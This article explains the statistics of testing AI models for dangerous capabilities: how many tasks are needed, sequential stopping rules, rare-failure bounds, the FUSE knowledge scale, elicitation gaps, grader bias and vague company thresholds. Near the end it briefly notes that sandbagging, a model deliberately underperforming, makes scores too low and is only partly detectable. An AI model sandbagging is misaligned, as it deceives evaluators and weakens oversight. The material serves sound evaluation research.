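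A model that can solve 50% of the tasks won't score exactly 50% every time. The table shows roughly how many tasks give the evaluator an 80% chance of ruling the capability out.

| True rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10 |
| 30% | 20 |
| 40% | 40 |
| 50% | 160 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 58% | 3,800 |

When a model's score is close to the threshold, halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to tell which side the model is on. The best short fixed tests had an average error of one or two points in replays, and even that could change the decision for a model scoring 58%.

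### The cost of each mistake

The 5% standard treats a miss as acceptable one time in twenty, which may be far too often if the result is a model that helps someone make a weapon. A false alarm costs money and delays a release. Let q be the probability that the model is above the line. Treating it as safe has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss), and adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). Treating it as safe is cheaper only if

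q < (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A model can be treated as below the threshold only if q, the probability that its true success rate is above the threshold, is low enough. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, q has to be below 9%. If it is a hundred times as bad, q has to be below 1%. Assuming that every true rate was equally likely before the test, q is about 7% after the model solves 25 of 50 tasks and 0.2% after it solves 100 of 200. The 50-task test is therefore long enough if a miss is ten times as bad, but not if it is a hundred times as bad. Someone has to decide how much worse a miss is, because the test results only help to estimate q.

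Examiners have used this reasoning for a long time. *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007) describes pass-or-fail tests in which the examiner sets a separate penalty for each kind of mistake. The computer then picks each question to minimize the expected penalty after the answer.

### Rare successes and rare failures

For some risks the line is close to zero. A company may want to know whether its model ever gives usable instructions for a nerve agent, and a rate of one in 200 would be too high. If n independent trials produce no failure of the safeguards, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which

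(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When a model has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. That limit is almost 6% after 50 trials and 0.6% after 500. At a failure rate of 0.6%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 45% chance of causing at least one failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If 5% of all possible prompts always defeat the safeguards, a set of 50 random prompts has about an 8% chance of containing none of them. Running each prompt ten times gives 500 trials but leaves that chance unchanged.

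A subset can miss rare failures while estimating the score almost perfectly. If a model fails on five items of a 1,000-item safety benchmark, a random subset of 100 items misses all five 59% of the time. The estimated score is then 100%, only half a point too high. Careful selection can make this worse. metabench drops items that more than 95% of models pass, and adaptive tests rarely choose such items, but a failure on one of them may be the most surprising kind.

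In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) describes optstop, his program from the UK AI Security Institute. It stops an evaluation once a 97% interval for the success rate is narrow enough, by default 5 percentage points wide. If the estimated rate is below 1%, the program applies a stricter rule, multiplying the interval's width by five before checking it. In a simple calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, about 70 trials without a success satisfy the ordinary rule, and about 350 satisfy the stricter one.

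Pilditch tried the program in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points. None of the nine success rates was below 1%, so he tested the stricter rule separately. In a simulation with right-or-wrong answers, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time. This is a serious weakness near a threshold because, if the misses are equally common on both sides, the true rate is above the interval about 10% of the time instead of 3%.

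### Stopping when the evidence favours one side

A precise score is often more than the decision requires. Estimating a true rate of 20% to within 2.5 points at optstop's default confidence level takes about 1,200 independent answers, while about ten can show that the model is below 60%. The sequential probability ratio test stops as soon as the evidence for one side is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it for quality control, and psychometricians later adapted it to exams. With the line at 60%, it works as follows:

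1. Choose a lower rate that is clearly acceptable, say 50%.
2. Start with a ratio of 1. After each answer, multiply the ratio by the chance of that answer at a rate of 60%, divided by its chance at 50%. A correct answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a wrong answer by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.
3. Classify the model as above the line if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and as below it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm for a model at 50%, and β is the accepted chance of a miss for a model at 60%.
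4. Otherwise ask another question, up to a maximum length.

If α and β are both 5%, the limits are 19 and 0.053. For a model that gets half the questions right, the ratio is 0.36 after 50 questions, so the test continues. It stops after about 145 questions and classifies the model as below the line.

A fixed-length test with the same two error rates needs about 265 questions for every model. The average length of the sequential test depends on the model's true rate:

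| True rate | Average number of questions |
|---|---|
| 30% | 30 |
| 40% | 50 |
| 50% | 130 |
| 55% | 210 |
| 60% | 130 |
| 80% | 30 |

The evaluator can weight the two mistakes differently by changing α and β. With a 1% chance of a miss and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the limits become 9.9 and 0.011. A model that gets half of the questions right then has to answer about 220 questions before the test clears it, while a model that gets 80% right triggers the alarm after about 23.

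Psychometricians call the range between the two rates the indifference region, because either verdict is acceptable for a test-taker in it. They often centre it on the pass mark, which would be a bad choice for a dangerous capability. If the threshold is 60% and the region runs from 55% to 65%, the test would clear a model exactly at the threshold about half the time. The threshold should be at the top of the region instead.

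Thompson (2011), in *Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing*, simulated 10,000 test-takers for each of several pass-or-fail designs. Because he used an item response model, the two rates were each item's chances of a correct answer at two ability levels, one below the pass mark and one above it. The fixed-length tests used the items that carry the most information at the pass mark, and the variable-length tests had between 20 and 200 items.

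| Test | Average number of items | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 200 items | 200 | 96.1% |
| Fixed, 50 items | 50 | 93.6% |
| Stop when the interval for ability excludes the pass mark | 52 | 95.7% |
| Sequential ratio test | 56 | 96.2% |
| Generalised ratio test | 48 | 96.1% |

The generalised version compares the most probable ability on each side of the indifference region, instead of two fixed abilities. All these tests need a maximum length, because someone exactly at the pass mark might otherwise have to answer every item in the bank. The tests were short on average partly because most of the simulated people were well above or below the pass mark, so a developer whose models are all approaching a threshold would shorten its tests by much less.

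Thompson's guide explains that the items with the most information at the pass mark are the same for every test-taker, so choosing them doesn't require an adaptive algorithm. This makes the method simple to run but exposes the same items in every test.

Calibration is harder. According to the guide, item response models may need up to 1,000 test-takers. A simpler approach needs far fewer because it only compares how often two known groups, such as licensed professionals and students, answer each item correctly. But if no AI model has the dangerous capability yet, there are no models to form the more capable group. Human experts could form it instead, though items that are difficult for people may be easy for models, and vice versa.

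*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that reliable early stopping needs a valid sequential rule. If an evaluator instead recalculates the ordinary 95% bound at five evenly spaced checks and stops once it falls below the threshold, they would wrongly clear a model exactly at the threshold about 13% of the time rather than 5%.

### FUSE: an ability scale for dangerous knowledge

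*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assesses dangerous capabilities by measuring what a model knows about chemistry and biology, how well it resists someone who keeps pressing for dangerous help, and how usable its answers are when it complies. Only the knowledge measure uses item response theory. Twelve commercial models answered all 3,773 four-option questions, 1,938 in biology and 1,835 in chemistry.

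The formula is the Rasch model with a guessing floor of 0.25. Jin and colleagues give every item the same discrimination because twelve models are far too few to estimate 3,773 separate values. They calculate each item's difficulty from p, the share of the twelve models that pass it:

b = ln((1 − p)/(p − 0.25))

An item that nine of the models pass has a difficulty of −0.7. If ten pass it, the difficulty is −1.3, so one model's answer can change an item's difficulty by more than half a unit. The formula doesn't work when three or fewer models pass, because p is then no higher than the guessing rate. Jin and colleagues set p to 0.251 for all such items, which gives them a difficulty of 6.6. If four models pass, the difficulty is only 2.1.

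The scale is therefore least reliable for the hardest items, which are also the most likely to reveal a new level of knowledge. The guessing floor adds to the problem, because the formula treats a correct answer to a very hard question as probably a lucky guess. For an average model, a correct answer to an item of difficulty 6.6 counts less than a hundredth as much as a correct answer to an item that matches the model's ability.

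With all the items, the standard errors of the ability estimates are between 0.09 and 0.16, assuming that the difficulties are exactly right. To rule out with 95% confidence that a model reaches the threshold, its estimated ability would have to be 0.15 to 0.26 below it. Allowing for uncertainty in the difficulties typically adds only 0.03 to 0.04 to the standard error, but it adds 0.19 for the weakest results. With 100 random questions from one subject, the standard error would be about 0.4 to 0.7, and the estimate would have to be 0.6 to 1.2 below the threshold. For comparison, the three strongest models in biology, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, have abilities of 1.59, 1.20 and 1.04.

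These standard errors apply to accuracy on the whole question bank, which is mostly ordinary science. Only 304 questions deal with hazards, and 265 of those are about chemistry. Ranking the models by accuracy on the 304 questions gives nearly the same order as ranking them on the full bank, with a rank correlation of 0.93. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaces GPT-5.5 in first place, but its lead of 1.3 points is well within the standard error of 2.6 points. Only 39 of the hazard questions are about biology, so a model that gets 80% of them right has a standard error of 6.4 points. More general science questions would not help a regulator who cares about hazards.

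The questions are also public, so models may have seen them in training. Jin and colleagues say their results support the precision of the estimates within this bank but don't show that the estimates measure real dangerous ability.

### Frequent checks with few questions

Short tests are most useful for safety when they let a developer test more often. A developer could run thirty questions every day, which it can't do with a complete set of dangerous-capability tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. It recommends combining occasional deep assessments with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring.

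Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints during training. The first nine can each solve 30% of the tasks, and the last can solve 55%. With the limits of 19 and 0.053, the sequential test would use about 30 questions for each of the first nine and 210 for the last, or 480 in total. Ten fixed tests of 265 questions each would use 2,650. The developer could use some of the roughly 2,170 questions saved to test the last checkpoint thoroughly.

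False alarms add up when tests are frequent. If each test of a model at 50% has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twenty independent tests would produce at least one 64% of the time. That is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a longer test. Misses are more dangerous, and repeating a test protects against them only if the questions change, because a model that scores unusually low on one set of questions will probably do so again on the same set.

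### Too few tasks and too few models near the line

The most realistic tests of dangerous capabilities often have too few tasks to be worth shortening, because each task can take weeks to write and hours to run. If the threshold is a 60% success rate, an evaluator using 20 tasks can rule the capability out with 95% confidence only if the model solves seven or fewer. With 10 tasks, the limit is two. Even if the model solves none of the 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

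There may also be few models near the threshold to calibrate on. If the threshold is above every existing model, the developer has to extrapolate, and most methods based on data from weak models performed badly on much stronger ones. If the test is replaced or shortened, someone also has to work out where the old threshold falls on the new test.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the time horizons of seven models that METR measured on two versions of its test. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose 1.21 times as fast on the new version as on the old one, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39.

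If a threshold is three doublings above a model with known results on both versions, the time horizon would have to grow eightfold on the old version and about 12-fold on the new one, with a range of 8 to 18 from the uncertainty in the slope alone. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference between the two scales would take 23 to 31 shared models, depending on the test. Linking a short test to a full one is easier if the short test consists of items from the full one, but the question of whether the scales differ also arises whenever a developer replaces leaked items with new ones.

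### Errors that more questions don't reduce

A model may do badly because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. The best-practice document for automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, includes experiments to improve elicitation. Costa notes that scores measured with a fixed computing budget can understate what a system can do and change how systems rank.

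Suppose a model could solve 65% of the dangerous tasks with good elicitation, which puts it above the 60% threshold, but solves only 50% in the evaluator's setup. A 50-question test would wrongly rule out the capability about a third of the time, and a 200-question test would do so almost 90% of the time. The longer test errs more often because it estimates the 50% rate more precisely, so its upper bound is more likely to fall below 60%.

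The evaluator could allow for this by adding a safety margin to the upper bound. If better elicitation might add 15 points, the bound of 56% from the 200-question test becomes 71%, and the test no longer rules out the capability. Choosing the margin takes judgement, because the gain from a better setup can't be measured until someone builds one.

Evaluators have another reason to use fewer questions if they use the answers saved to improve elicitation. With 800 answers, an evaluator could test one setup on 800 questions, with a standard error of 1.8 points, or four setups on 200 questions each, with a standard error of 3.5 points. If the best of the four setups raises the score by ten points, the second plan is clearly better. If the setups are equally good and their errors are independent, picking the highest of the four scores makes the result about four points too high on average, but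 the evaluator can correct for this by testing the winning setup on new questions. Sandbagging, like weak elicitation, makes the score too low, and the available checks detect only some forms of sandbagging.

Marking can introduce an error too. Jin and colleagues used a language model to score how well other models resisted pressure for dangerous help, on a scale from 0 to 100. On 50 conversations, its average score was 82.5, while three human experts gave an average of 58.7. If the safety requirement were 70 points, the language model's average would pass and the experts' average would fail. The gap was 40 points for conversations the language model had labelled unsafe and 17 points for those it had labelled safe. By comparison, the choice of test scenarios added an uncertainty of at most about 2.6 points in either direction. Jin and colleagues therefore use these scores to rank models and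 not to measure absolute risk.

Empty replies had an even larger effect. Three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of the turns, probably because of a filter outside the model, and the scoring counted these empty replies as successful refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.6, but would have scored 23.7 if every completely silent conversation had counted as zero. The lower figure is deliberately pessimistic, since the model did very well when it replied. But the high score would no longer be good evidence of safety if someone stole the model or the company switched off the filter.

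### Thresholds in company policies and official guidance

A statistical test needs a measurable threshold, and companies rarely provide one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve AI developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

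All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no condition that an outsider could measure. Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair measurable signs of risk with measurable safeguards, so that when risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too. If a company defines its threshold only as "severe" risk, nobody can calculate how many questions a test needs, because the company hasn't specified what score would count as severe.

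The wording also has legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish such policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own policy, but Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The 2025 assessment doesn't cover later revisions to the policies.

NIST's *New Report* presents NIST AI 800-3, statistical guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February 2026. The guidance recommends that evaluators explicitly choose a statistical model for their results and disclose its assumptions. It also recommends that they state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, or generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions.

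The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can decide whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold. If a model solves 100 of a benchmark's 200 dangerous tasks, its benchmark accuracy is 50%, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from run-to-run variation. Its generalised accuracy could be as high as 56%. A regulator worried about what people could do with the model needs the second figure, since criminals won't limit themselves to tasks from the benchmark.

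NIST demonstrates one such statistical model on the answers of 22 AI models to three benchmarks. It is a generalised linear mixed model, a type of regression that here treats question difficulties as random draws from a distribution. It gave narrower error margins for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions.

The same analysis separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question, which is useful for judging risk. Suppose two models both solve 50% of dangerous tasks, but one always solves the same half while the other has a 50% chance of solving each task. Someone who can try five times and recognise a correct answer would succeed on 50% of tasks with the first model and 97% with the second. Both models would fall on the same side of a threshold set on the average score.

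NIST doesn't say how to set a capability threshold or how certain a developer should be before declaring a model below one. Those decisions can matter more than any test score. For example, a company's policy might require stronger safeguards if AI speeds up its research by a certain amount, or if the company expects it to. The company could then meet the threshold because of what it expects from future models, even if its current ones show no such speed-up.

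No test of the current models could settle whether that expectation is right, however many questions it used, because the answer depends on a forecast. Outsiders have little public data for checking such forecasts. In Costa's audit of 62 AI systems, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.
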